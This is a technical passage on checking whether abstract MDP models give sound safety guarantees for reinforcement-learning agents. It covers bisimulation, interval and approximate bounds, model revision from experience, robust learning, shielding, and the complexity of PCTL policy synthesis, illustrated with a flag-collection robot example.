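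The flag-collection AMDP is not bisimilar to its concrete MDP, partly because their time scales differ. The robot needs many steps to reach RoomB from the middle of HallB, but only one from the doorway. Branching bisimulation removes this obstacle by comparing, for each other class C, the probability that the process stays in its current class until it enters C. According to Spork and colleagues, this relation preserves a variant of PCTL*. It cannot preserve the next-step operator or limits on the number of steps.

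The other reason is that the AMDP leaves out some of the robot's choices. The robot can cross from HallB to RoomB with a capture probability of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, but the AMDP includes only the 0.05 crossing. The robot can also wait, or leave a room without its flag.

A robot that always crosses in the hidden part, picks up each flag and keeps moving uses none of these extra possibilities. From every cell on its way through HallB, it is as likely to enter the next room as in the AMDP, so it reaches the goal with exactly the verified probability. This explains why the York team's trained agents matched their abstract policies. However, the blocking rule also allows some behaviour that the AMDP does not represent accurately.

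### Lower and upper bounds

If the grouped states behave differently from one another, the engineer can settle for a one-sided guarantee. For the interval MDPs described earlier, a model checker computes the result twice, once with the least favourable probabilities and once with the most favourable. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true result lies between these two.

The reason is the same as for value iteration. If the lower values for n − 1 steps are not too high, the lower value for n steps cannot be too high either, because the model checker takes the minimum over all the probabilities that the intervals allow, and these include the true ones.

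Suppose the AMDP gives the capture probability at each doorway as an interval from the hidden to the direct value. The bounds on reaching the goal are then:

| Route | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| direct to the goal with flag D | 1 | 1 |
| RoomB (policy A) | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| RoomB and RoomC (policy B) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| RoomC and RoomE (policy C) | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The route through RoomB certainly meets a requirement of 0.70, wherever the robot crosses, and certainly fails one of 0.95. Whether it meets the required 0.75 is undecided. The only deterministic route that certainly meets C1 is the direct one, which fails C2, so requiring certainty rules out every deterministic policy that the York search accepted.

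The camera intervals do not account for waiting. If the engineer adds the option to stay in a room, the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal is 0 for every route, because the robot might stay forever. The probability of never being caught changes less, since waiting carries no risk, but repeated crossings still reduce it.

Game-based abstraction can give tighter bounds. An opponent picks the concrete state within each group, so it cannot combine the worst values of different states. Replacing the opponent with a helpful player gives the upper bound.

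Consider a hall with two squares and one option, which succeeds, ends in capture or leaves the robot in the hall for another attempt:

| Square | Success | Capture | Another attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Interval | 0.3–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.6 |

If the robot tries until it succeeds or is caught, its probability of success is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 from square 1 and 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 from square 2. Moving between the squares makes no difference, so both bounds in the game are 0.75. With intervals, the worst case combines square 2's success probability with square 1's capture probability, which gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The best case is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86. If the owner requires a success probability of at least 0.7, the game is enough to show that the robot meets the requirement, but the intervals are too wide to settle it.

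When the model checker works with probability bounds, the inner formula of a nested formula may be certainly true in some states, certainly false in others and undecided in the rest. To compute a lower bound on the probability of reaching states where the inner formula holds, the model checker has to treat the inner formula as false in the undecided states, and to compute an upper bound it has to treat it as true there.

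### Approximate abstraction

A third possibility is to allow the grouped states to differ slightly and calculate how much this affects the result. Spork and colleagues compare several relations of this kind. The best known is ε-bisimulation, which relates states s and t with the same labels if, for every set of states A,

P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε,

and the same holds with s and t exchanged. R(A) contains all the states related to some state in A. Each state can thus imitate every step of the other, except for a probability of at most ε. With ε = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation.

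Small errors accumulate over a mission. For any property that depends only on the first k steps, the probabilities for s and t differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For the probability of eventually reaching a goal, the difference is at most

ε · E(N),

where N is the number of steps until the process reaches either the goal or a state from which it can no longer reach the goal, and E(N) is its expected value.

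Both bounds apply to the doorway whose capture probability is 0.09 instead of 0.07, which gives ε = 0.02. On policy C's route, the robot changes rooms ten times if no camera catches it, and about nine times on average. The first bound is therefore 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, and the second is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. Either one guarantees a success probability of only 0.60, compared with the true value of 0.747.

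Spork and colleagues give examples in which each bound is exact, so no general formula can improve on these bounds. The bounds are loose here because they allow for an error of 0.02 at every change of room, while the AMDP is wrong at only one doorway. An engineer who knows this can multiply 0.02 by the expected number of attempts to cross that doorway, which is 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 1.83. The error is then at most 0.037, and the guaranteed probability is 0.744, close to the true value.

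Such bounds suit the abstract model better than the concrete one because the possible error grows with the number of steps, and the abstract model takes fewer. With ε = 0.02, the possible error over 100 single moves is 0.87. The bounds also hold for approximate versions of weak and branching bisimulation, which allow for different time scales. However, Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether two states are related by an approximate branching bisimulation is NP-complete, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely.

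The bound for eventually reaching a goal requires separate labels for states from which the goal cannot be reached. Without these labels, two nearly identical states can have very different probabilities of reaching it. For example, one robot never leaves a hall, while another leaves with probability 0.001 per step and then reaches the goal. The two are ε-bisimilar for ε = 0.001, but the first reaches the goal with probability 0 and the second with probability 1.

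An engineer who groups states by similarity also has to compare all the states in a group with each other, because small differences between neighbours can add up. For example, 21 states might move to a target with probabilities 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. Each is within 0.05 of its neighbours, but merging all the neighbours would group a state that never moves to the target with one that always does.

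For nested formulas, a small error can change whether the inner formula holds and so greatly change the outer probability. Spork and colleagues describe an existing result that avoids this by covering only robust formulas. A formula is robust if, in every state, each of its parts either still holds with stricter probability thresholds or fails even with looser ones. In *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL*, Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2021) instead relax the meaning of the formulas. If one state satisfies a formula up to some error, a similar state satisfies it up to a larger error that they calculate from the formula. This error grows only linearly with the number of steps.

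### When an agent can realise an abstract policy

All these conditions compare an abstract model with behaviour that already exists. In ARL, the engineer builds the AMDP first and needs to know whether the agent can learn behaviour that matches it. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives a condition for this.

An abstract action is realisable if a single policy for the room nearly matches the abstract model from every cell through which the agent can enter. From each of these cells, the discounted probability of leaving for each neighbouring room may be at most β lower than in the model, and the discounted reward collected in the room, after scaling, may be at most α lower. The policy ends as soon as the agent leaves the room.

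Not every division into rooms allows this. In one example, the discount factor is 0.95, and the abstract model gives a value of 0.6 for reaching the next room. The exit is 11 steps from one entry cell, which gives 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57, and 21 steps from another, which gives 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34. With a tolerance of 0.09, the abstract action is realisable from the first cell but not the second.

Cipollone and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the abstract probabilities depend on the previous room as well as the current one. In the earlier example of a two-square hall, an option succeeded with probability 0.9 from the near square and 0.7 from the far one. If the agent always enters at the near square when it comes from one room and at the far square when it comes from another, the abstract model can store both probabilities instead of their average.

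If every abstract action is realisable, the agent can learn each room separately and combine the results. The total discounted reward then falls short of the abstract policy's value by at most

α / (1 − γ)² + β · |S̄| / ((1 − γ)² · (1 − γ̄)),

where |S̄| is the number of abstract states and γ̄ is the discount factor of the abstract model. The condition is weaker than bisimulation. Cipollone and colleagues prove that every bisimulation gives a perfectly realisable abstraction, with α = β = 0, and that some perfectly realisable abstractions are not bisimulations.

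The bound is too loose to certify a model like the York one. With 448 abstract states, γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9 and α = 0, limiting the loss to the value of one flag requires a β of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The definition scales the probabilities by 1 − γ, so this β corresponds to an error of about two in a million in each discounted probability.

The theorem also concerns discounted rewards, while C1 concerns a probability. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the discounted value is never higher than the probability of success, so a value of at least 0.75 would prove C1. But with γ = 0.99, even a robot that always succeeds has a value below 0.75 if its route takes more than 28 steps. Raising γ to 0.9999 solves this, since a certain success after 200 steps then has a value of 0.98, but it makes the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the error bound 10,000 times as large.

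The learning method of Cipollone and colleagues is more directly useful for ARL. For each room, it maximises the reward subject to a minimum discounted probability of leaving for each neighbouring room, so a robot trained this way could not satisfy its restrictions by waiting. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially. The algorithm lowers the abstract rewards if they prove too optimistic, but it does not change the division into rooms.

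For C1, a similar condition without discounting is sufficient. From every cell where the robot can enter a room on its route, the learned policy must take it to the next planned room without being caught, with at least the probability in the AMDP. The product of these probabilities along the route is then at least the verified probability of reaching the goal. For policy A, this condition requires the robot to get through RoomB's doorway with probability at least 0.95 in each direction and always complete the other parts of the route. C2 also requires it to pick up the flags.

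An engineer could test this after training, one room at a time. Policy A has a wide margin for error, because it would still succeed with probability 0.88 if the robot's chance of getting through each of the two crossings were 0.94 instead of 0.95. Policy C has little margin, because if the robot's chance of getting through each of the four guarded crossings were one percentage point lower than modelled, it would reach the goal with probability 0.94² × 0.92² ≈ 0.748.

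## Correcting the abstract model from experience

Mason extends ARL with knowledge revision to deal with errors in the abstract model. Knowledge revision uses the agent's experience to correct the AMDP, then searches for a new policy.

### The revision loop

The extended method repeats four steps:

1. Search for abstract policies that meet the constraints in the current AMDP, and choose one.
2. Train the agent under the restrictions of that policy.
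3. Run the learned policy in the concrete environment and check whether it meets the constraints.
4. If it does not, store the abstract policy with its Q-table, update the probabilities and rewards in the AMDP, and return to step 1.

The loop ends when a learned policy passes the check or time runs out. To update the abstract model, the software can run each option of the abstract policy many times and calculate the average rewards and the frequency of each outcome. The engineer can also enter information from other sources.

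Suppose the camera between RoomC and RoomE catches a robot in the hidden part with probability 0.15, but the AMDP lists this probability as 0.07. Policy C then succeeds with probability 0.95² × 0.85² ≈ 0.65 and fails the check. Updating the AMDP with the observed average raises the listed probability to about 0.15, so the next search rejects policy C.

A check can fail because the AMDP is wrong or because the agent has had too little training, but the loop updates the AMDP in either case. For example, a robot that still makes half its crossings at RoomE in partial view has an average capture rate of 0.105, which is above policy C's limit of 0.088. The updated AMDP would correctly describe this half-trained robot, but the search would then drop policy C, even though more training could have made it safe.

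The check can also pass an unsafe policy. If the true capture probability is 0.09, policy C narrowly violates C1, but its observed success rate in 10,000 test missions would still reach 0.75 about 27 per cent of the time.

### Unknown transitions and forbidden areas

An engineer who trusts the AMDP leaves out transitions that cannot happen. For knowledge revision, the engineer has to include every transition that might turn out to exist, because the update only changes numbers. In flag collection, Mason adds a doorway between every pair of adjacent areas and gives the unknown ones a capture probability of 1. Since the model then predicts certain capture there, the search rejects policies that depend on such a doorway. (The printed code also gives the open passage between the two halls a capture probability of 1. This would cut the robot off from RoomB, RoomC and RoomE, so it is presumably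 a mistake.)

The loop cannot add new states. If the agent discovered a new room, the engineer would have to add commands to the PRISM file and new policy parameters by hand. If the room held a seventh flag, the number of flag combinations would double to 128.

The robot may never try an unknown doorway, even if the model includes it. The chance of getting through the doorway is 0 in the AMDP, so the blocking rule, applied literally, stops the robot from trying it under every policy. The engineer would have to learn from another source that the doorway is open.

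The robot may also never observe some known areas. Suppose the camera at RoomA is broken, but the AMDP still includes its capture probability of 0.06. A robot that fetches flags D and A would reach the goal with certainty and earn 3, which is better than policy A on both objectives. Policy A never lets the robot enter RoomA, and the loop ends as soon as policy A passes the check. The loop therefore tends to correct errors that make the chosen policy look too safe, but it can leave errors that make other policies look too dangerous.

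### Reusing Q-values

The agent has to train again after each revision, but it can keep part of what it has learned. The software compares the new abstract policy with every stored one. If the new policy and a stored policy allow the same transition, with the same abstract starting state, option and destination, the software copies the Q-values of all concrete states in that starting state. The other Q-values start at arbitrary values.

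For example, policies A and B both send a robot with flag D from HallA to HallB, so a robot that switches from policy A to policy B keeps its Q-values for crossing HallA. Once the robot also holds flag B, policy A sends it from HallB to HallA but policy B sends it to RoomC, so it has to relearn that part.

The comparison ignores the transition probabilities, which is reasonable because the agent learned its Q-values in the concrete environment, where errors in the AMDP did not affect the outcome of a crossing. The copied values may still be wrong for the new policy, since they include rewards from later parts of the old route. Mason uses them only as a starting point. The method requires a Q-table, so it does not work for agents that store their values in a neural network.

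### The tests

Mason ran 30 experiments per case study, each with different errors in the AMDP. A random procedure changed up to four transition probabilities and the values of up to two flags. In the hand-washing study, it changed the cost of a prompt at each stage instead of the flags.

| | Flag collection | Hand-washing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a safe policy | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
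| After one revision | 16 | 30 |
| After two revisions | 7 | 0 |
| After three revisions | 3 | 0 |
| Training time without old Q-values | 204 s | 156 s |
| Training time with old Q-values | 180 s | 141 s |
| Time saved | 11.8% | 9.6% |

In the other four flag-collection runs, the search found no safe abstract policy for the corrected AMDP, either because none existed or because it missed the few that did.

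Mason attributes the difference between the case studies to what the agent can observe. The hand-washing restrictions let the agent reach every stage of the task, so one training run reveals all the errors in the abstract model. In flag collection, an error in a forbidden room is found only when a later policy sends the robot there.

Reusing the old Q-values explains only part of the time savings. Mason also lowered the exploration rate for the agents that reused them, from 0.6 to 0.5 in flag collection and from 0.5 to 0.3 in hand-washing, and taking fewer random steps shortens a mission by itself. With unchanged settings, the benefit was smaller. Preparing the Q-table for flag collection took another 6.9 seconds on average. If the 180 seconds exclude this time, the net saving is about 8 per cent. The advantage was largest at the start of training, when the reward in flag collection was about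 50 per cent higher.

The results describe the final policies, but the agent has to complete a training run under a wrong AMDP before each revision. Three revisions mean four training runs, or 400,000 missions at 100,000 per run. In the example with a capture probability of 0.15, even a robot that followed policy C perfectly would be captured in about 35,000 of its first 100,000 missions, compared with 22,000 under the modelled probability. Knowledge revision can repair such a policy only after these losses have occurred.

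Mason also proposes a design for systems already in use, but did not test it. The design would keep updating the AMDP and recheck the current policy before each action. If the policy no longer met the constraints, a simple backup would take over while the agent learned a new one. Mason suggests calling the caregiver as a backup, or having the robot wait or go to the exit. These backups avoid immediate danger, but always calling or always waiting breaks the constraints.

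### How many crossings an estimate needs

The loop gives PRISM an average as if it were exact, whether it comes from ten crossings or ten thousand. A confidence interval also shows how far the average may be from the true probability. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compare several ways to compute one. After n crossings, of which a share p̂ ended in capture, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

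p̂ ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

which contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − δ.

Suppose again that the AMDP gives the camera at RoomE a capture probability of 0.07 and the true value is 0.09. If exactly 9 per cent of the crossings end in capture, the 95 per cent interval excludes 0.07 once its half-width is below 0.02, which takes ln(40) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,600 crossings. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, needs only about 720.

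However, the observed share varies by chance and is below 9 per cent about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance that the Clopper–Pearson interval excludes 0.07, the engineer needs about 1,400 crossings, of which about 126 would end in capture. This is easy in a simulator, because 10,000 test missions under policy C already include about 18,000 crossings of this doorway.

A guarantee for the whole model needs more data, because all the intervals have to be right at once. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) follows the usual practice of dividing the permitted error among the unknown transitions. With Hoeffding's inequality and a half-width of 0.02, four cameras need about 6,300 crossings each, or 25,000 in total. Estimating each camera separately for each of the 64 flag combinations would require 256 estimates and about three million crossings.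 Most of this increase comes from splitting the data, since the smaller share of permitted error less than doubles the crossings needed per estimate.

Meggendorfer and colleagues use tighter intervals and leave out probabilities that cannot affect the result, which reduces the number of samples by up to a factor of 100. They also explain how to detect missing transitions if the engineer knows the smallest probability a real transition can have. For example, 72 crossings between HallA and HallB without a capture are enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an unknown camera that catches at least 5 per cent of robots.

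### Learning intervals instead of averages

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) use a loop much like Mason's but learn an interval MDP. After each round, they compute a robust policy, the one that performs best under the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals are correct, this worst-case performance is a lower bound on the policy's true performance. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) states the same guarantee for models whose states consist of several variables.

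The experiments of Suilen and colleagues show the danger of using averages, since policies based on single estimates often did worse in the true MDP than their models predicted. In one test, an agent with ten coins makes six bets, each with a 20 per cent chance of winning. The agent should not bet at all, but inaccurate estimates led it to a worse policy, and it needed nearly 10,000 games to recover. The robust policies avoided this mistake from the start.

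Suilen and colleagues explore with a different policy, which is optimal under the most favourable probabilities in the intervals. It visits parts of the environment that might turn out well, so it would send a robot through RoomA if the data did not yet rule out a broken camera. This addresses the problem of unobserved areas, but exploration has no safety limit. The method also requires the engineer to know which transitions are possible.

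Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the probabilities stay the same. For environments that change, Suilen and colleagues use intervals that can widen again when new observations contradict them, and limit the weight of old data. When they swapped the probabilities of two actions during a test, only this method found the new best policy. These intervals have no formal confidence guarantee.

For requirements without a time limit, such as C1, it is hard to plan how many samples to collect. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), no method can guarantee a given precision for these requirements with a number of samples polynomial in the input size. Existing methods instead report the best bound the data so far support.

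*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Calinescu, one of the developers of ARL, combines prior knowledge with a robot's observations to estimate ranges for how often ordinary events and rare failures occur. The method then verifies an interval model while the robot is working. The paper applies it to the inspection and repair of underwater structures.

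### Using what the probabilities have in common

Giving each transition probability its own interval ignores known relationships between the probabilities. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, write the probabilities as formulas with shared unknown parameters and keep only the parameter values that fit all the intervals.

The cameras in flag collection are suitable for this because, compared with the hidden part, they detect a robot twice as often in partial view and three times as often in direct view. Suppose the engineer knows these ratios and has measured detection probabilities of 0.05 to 0.11 for the hidden part of RoomE's doorway and 0.12 to 0.17 for the part in partial view. Halving the second interval gives 0.06 to 0.085, so the hidden probability must lie in this range. In the worst case, policy C then succeeds with probability 0.756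 and meets C1. With the first interval alone, the worst case would be 0.715.

In one of Schnitzer and colleagues' tests, a Mars rover collects samples while communicating over two unreliable channels. After 100,000 simulated runs, separate intervals bounded the best policy's success probability only between 0 and 0.80, while shared parameters narrowed the range to between 0.49 and 0.52. Both calculations used the same data and a 99.9 per cent confidence level.

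Sometimes no parameter values fit all the intervals. For example, if the direct view at RoomE had an interval of 0.30 to 0.36, the hidden probability would have to be at least 0.10, which contradicts the other measurements. This is evidence that the assumed ratios are wrong. Mason's loop adjusts each number separately, so it does not provide this check.

### Staying safe while the model improves

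Two methods from 2026 use learned models to build a shield that restricts an agent during training. The shield permits only actions or action distributions from which the requirement can still be met.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield with data the agent collects during training, so the agent does not have to finish a training run under a wrong model. They assume the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. If the data put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

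In flag collection, the interval for every guarded doorway would initially run from almost 0 to almost 1. A robust shield would keep the robot away from all of these doorways, and the intervals could never shrink without data from crossings. An optimistic shield would let the robot collect that data but expose it to risks above the limit.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by requiring data from earlier runs or a simulator before the agent starts. The method learns sets of possible transition probabilities from these data and builds a shield for the worst case. The agent then stays within the permitted risk during and after training, with a chosen level of confidence. In the experiments, rewards rose with the number of samples, while shields based on single estimates of the probabilities sometimes violated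 the safety requirement. The guarantee does not cover the earlier runs that supply the data.

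## Why no policy may be returned although one exists

The York search found no safe policy in four of the 30 revision runs for flag collection. Mason could not tell whether one existed, because the algorithm can confirm that a particular policy is safe but cannot show that no safe policy exists.

The search may stop too early, or it may not cover the type of policy that is safe. The abstract model can also rule out behaviour that would be safe in the concrete MDP. For some nested PCTL formulas, no algorithm can decide whether a satisfying policy exists.

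### Too few draws

If a share p of all policies is acceptable, a search that draws N policies at random misses all of them with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

In flag collection, p depends on the choices along a route, not on the total number of policies, because parameters for situations that never arise on the route have no effect. HallA and HallB offer three options each, and RoomC and RoomD two each. Policy A's route needs the right option three times in HallA, twice in HallB and twice in RoomD, so a random draw produces it with probability

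(1/3)⁵ × (1/2)² = 1/972.

Policy C's route needs two more correct choices in RoomC, so the probability of drawing it is 1/3,888. A search of 10,000 draws therefore has a 0.003 per cent chance of missing policy A's route, but a 7.6 per cent chance of missing policy C's. Reducing the chance of missing policy C's route to 1 per cent would take about 17,900 draws, or 81 minutes at Mason's average speed.

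The same calculation probably explains why Mason's published results are missing one of the model's 15 distinct safe pairs of success probability and reward. To produce the rarest pair, the robot visits RoomB or RoomC, leaves to fetch flag D, and returns for the other room. Only about one draw in 26,000 produces this route, so 10,000 draws miss it with probability 0.68. Missing this pair did no harm, because policy B dominates it.

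Safe policies are much more common than the best ones. A robot that fetches flag A, then flag D, then goes to the goal satisfies both constraints, and one draw in 18 produces this route. All the safe routes together account for about 9 per cent of draws. Mason's first safe policy came at draw 47. With a 9 per cent rate, the chance of waiting that long is about 1.4 per cent, so the search may have differed from the printed code.

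The revised AMDP is harder to search because it has more doorways. RoomB and RoomE have at least two exits each instead of one, so a random draw produces policy C's route with probability at most 1 in 7,776, and 10,000 draws miss it with probability at least 0.28. Mason does not report how many policies the search tried in the four failed runs. If 10,000 draws find no safe policy, the share of safe policies is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even then, a space of 4 × 10⁹⁹ policies could contain more than 10⁹⁶ safe ones.

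The genetic algorithms that Mason recommends would not help at first, because the York algorithm gives its candidate generator only the safe policies found so far, and there are none until the first success. A guided search would also have to keep policies that narrowly fail, such as one that reaches the goal with probability 0.74. Mason also suggests keeping the parts of an earlier policy that a revision does not affect and searching only the rest. This would be faster, but it could miss a safe policy that takes an entirely different route.

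### Policies outside the search

More draws do not help if the search never considers the right kind of policy. Suppose the owner wants the robot to reach the goal with probability at least 0.85 and earn more than 3. The only deterministic routes that are safe enough pass through at most one guarded room, and none of them earns more than 2.85, so the York search would return nothing however long it ran. A robot that takes the RoomB route with probability 0.6 and the route through RoomC and RoomE with probability 0.4 meets both limits:

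- success: 0.6 × 0.9025 + 0.4 × 0.7806 ≈ 0.854
- reward: 0.6 × 2.85 + 0.4 × 4.50 ≈ 3.51

Choosing the longer route with any probability from 0.09 to 0.43 works. The limit again has to apply to the average over all missions, because the longer route alone is not safe enough.

A search can also fail because the policies it considers have too little memory. In the four-state task, for example, only policies with memory can succeed within four steps with probability at least 0.55.

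Some requirements need unlimited memory, as Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006) note in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*. An example is the formula

P>0 [ G (¬open ∧ P>0 [F open]) ].

A PCTL constraint can require a positive probability that a valve stays shut forever while always having some chance of opening later. A policy can satisfy this by opening the valve with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so the valve stays shut forever with probability at least 1/2. The policy needs unlimited memory to count the steps. With finite memory, the chance of opening could not keep shrinking towards zero, so the valve would almost surely open on runs where opening always remained possible.

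### An abstract model that is too pessimistic

An engineer who does not trust the robot to find the hidden part of a doorway might enter the direct-view probabilities in the AMDP. The safest route past a camera then succeeds with probability only 0.72, which violates C1, and a robot that avoids all the cameras earns exactly 2, which violates C2. No deterministic policy satisfies both constraints, although the York team's agents learned three good policies in the same building.

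Choosing randomly between routes still helps here: a robot that is equally likely to take the direct route and the RoomB route reaches the goal with probability 0.86 and earns a reward of 2.29. But if the owner required a reward above 3, no method could find a policy in this AMDP, because the highest reward among policies that end the mission and satisfy C1 is about 2.75. The trained agents under policies B and C nevertheless earned 3.62 and 4.50.

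The usual reply is abstraction refinement, which splits abstract states or options where the model is too coarse to give an answer. The procedure works with lower and upper bounds:

1. Compute both bounds for a policy.
2. If the lower bound meets the requirement, accept the policy. If the upper bound fails it, reject the policy.
3. Otherwise, find a state or option that contributes to the gap, split it, and return to the first step.

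For the RoomB route, the earlier bounds of 0.72 and 0.90 left C1 undecided. The engineer can split the option "go to RoomB" into "cross in direct view" and "cross outside direct view", and do the same for the way out. Outside direct view, each crossing succeeds with probability 0.90 to 0.95. The lower bound for the route rises to 0.9² = 0.81, which proves C1. The reward is at least 2.71, which proves C2. The engineer does not need to model the partial view and the hidden part separately.

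Policy C's route needs a finer split. Outside direct view, its lower bound is 0.9² × 0.86² ≈ 0.60, but modelling the hidden part separately raises it to 0.78. The route through all the rooms needs no split, because its upper bound of 0.62 already fails C1.

In a finite MDP, refinement ends at the latest when every abstract state contains a single concrete state, but it may never end if the states are continuous.

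Refinement also creates new work. The abstract policy now requires the robot to cross outside direct view, so the blocking rule has to remove the cells in direct view, and the engineer has to know where they are. The larger choice of options also makes random search less effective. If every guarded doorway has three separate crossings, HallA has five options, HallB seven and RoomB three. A random draw then produces policy A's route with both crossings in the hidden part once in

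5³ × 7² × 3 × 2² = 73,500 draws,

and 10,000 draws miss it with probability 0.87. An exact method such as linear programming does not have this problem, because it considers all the options together.

### How hard synthesis is

How hard it is to find a policy depends on the requirements and on which policies are allowed. The table describes this difficulty in standard terms from complexity theory. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. EXPTIME, 2EXPTIME and 3EXPTIME contain the problems that a computer can solve in exponential, doubly exponential and triply exponential time, respectively. If a problem is undecidable, no algorithm answers every case correctly.

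| Requirements | Policies allowed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits on reaching or avoiding states | all | polynomial time |
| PCTL with only the thresholds 0 and 1 | memoryless, randomised | NP-complete |
| PCTL with only the thresholds 0 and 1 | history-dependent, deterministic | EXPTIME-complete |
| Full PCTL | memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete |
| Full PCTL | memoryless, randomised | in EXPTIME |
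| Full PCTL | finite memory of any size | undecidable |
| Full PCTL | history-dependent | undecidable |
| Global window PCTL | history-dependent, deterministic | in 2EXPTIME |
| Global window PCTL | history-dependent, randomised | undecidable |
| Co-safe PCTL | history-dependent | in 3EXPTIME |
| Safe PCTL | history-dependent | open |

Publications disagree about two of these entries. Ohlmann and colleagues (2026) call PCTL synthesis with history-dependent policies undecidable in their introduction but list it as unknown in a table, explaining that the known proofs concern logics slightly richer than PCTL. However, the 2006 proof by Brázdil and colleagues needs only ordinary PCTL, so the problem is undecidable. Its formulas require that the process reach certain states with probability exactly 5/8, exactly 1 or above 0, or that a condition hold forever with probability 1. PCTL can express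 "exactly 5/8" as "at least 5/8 and at most 5/8", and any other number strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 5/8.

The proof encodes the run of a Minsky machine, a very simple computer with counters, in the choices of a policy. A general synthesis algorithm would therefore solve problems about these machines that no algorithm can solve. A slight change to the proof covers policies with finite memory. For these, a program can try larger and larger memories and will eventually find a policy if one exists. But there is no general rule for when to stop and conclude that none exists, the same difficulty that Mason faced.

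The other disagreement concerns memoryless randomised policies. Brázdil and colleagues cite earlier work for a bound of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022) write in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* that the earlier work proves only the weaker EXPTIME bound, and that they found no convincing argument for PSPACE.

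A second proof leads to the same conclusion about full PCTL. The satisfiability problem asks whether any Markov chain satisfies a given formula. Bordais and colleagues noted that an algorithm for synthesis would also solve this problem, whose decidability was open in 2022. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) has since proved that it is undecidable.

Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions that make synthesis possible. Bordais and colleagues study requirements with a step limit that must hold at every moment, such as "there is always at least a 0.95 chance of reaching a charger within five steps". Their logic can also compare the probabilities of different events. An algorithm can solve the problem for deterministic policies by working through the finitely many ways they can behave over five steps, but the problem is undecidable for randomised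 policies, which can behave in infinitely many ways. For a subclass without nested probabilities or strict inequalities, an algorithm can eventually confirm that no randomised policy meets the requirement, but it may run forever if one does.

Another restriction concerns whether finitely many steps can confirm that a formula holds. They can for co-safe formulas, which include reaching a goal with a given probability. Song, Feng and Zhang showed in *Planning for Stochastic Games with Co-Safe Objectives* (2015) that synthesis is decidable for these formulas, even with general history-dependent policies. For safe formulas, such as "avoid the cameras forever with probability at least 0.9", finitely many steps can reveal a violation but never confirm success. Whether synthesis is decidable for all safe formulas remains open.

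An engineer can also keep the full logic and restrict the kind of policy the algorithm searches for. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* describes an algorithm that finds policies that depend on only a limited part of the history. It translates the task into equations and inequalities whose solutions are the policies. The algorithm always terminates and is sound and complete for this class of policies, but the equations may be nonlinear and hard to solve.

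None of this undecidability affects C1 and C2, which contain no nested probabilities. For these constraints, exact synthesis over all policies takes polynomial time.

### Continuing PCTL

Continuing PCTL (CPCTL), Ohlmann and colleagues' logic for nested requirements, is a part of safe PCTL. Its grammar is

```
Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥q [ψ]
ψ ::= Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)
```

The operator W, "weak until", means Φ₁ holds until the second formula does, or forever if the second formula never holds. The grammar repeats Φ₁ on the right, so Φ₁ must still hold when Φ₂ does. CPCTL has no "or", no next-step operator and no ordinary until.

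These restrictions let the algorithm assign initial values to states. Each CPCTL formula has a literal projection, a list of the labels that a state must have or lack for the formula to hold there. A policy that is certain to stay forever in states that fit this list satisfies the whole formula. For "with probability at least 0.9, the robot always has at least a 0.95 chance of never being caught", the literal projection is "not caught". A robot that is certain never to be caught meets both probability limits. The algorithm therefore gives the value 1 to states from which a policy can stay within the projection with certainty, and 0 to all others.

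It then improves these values in rounds. For each state, the algorithm stores several lists of values. Each list has one number per path formula, and some policy achieves all the numbers in the list together. To build a new list for state s, the algorithm picks a distribution δ over the actions and one stored list for each possible next state. The new value for Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂) is

- 0 if Φ₁ does not hold in s,
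- 1 if both Φ₁ and Φ₂ hold in s,
- Σ_a δ(a) · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · v(s′) otherwise,

where v(s′) is the value in the list chosen for s′. An inner probability formula counts as true once its value reaches its threshold. The algorithm drops every list that another list matches or exceeds on all its entries.

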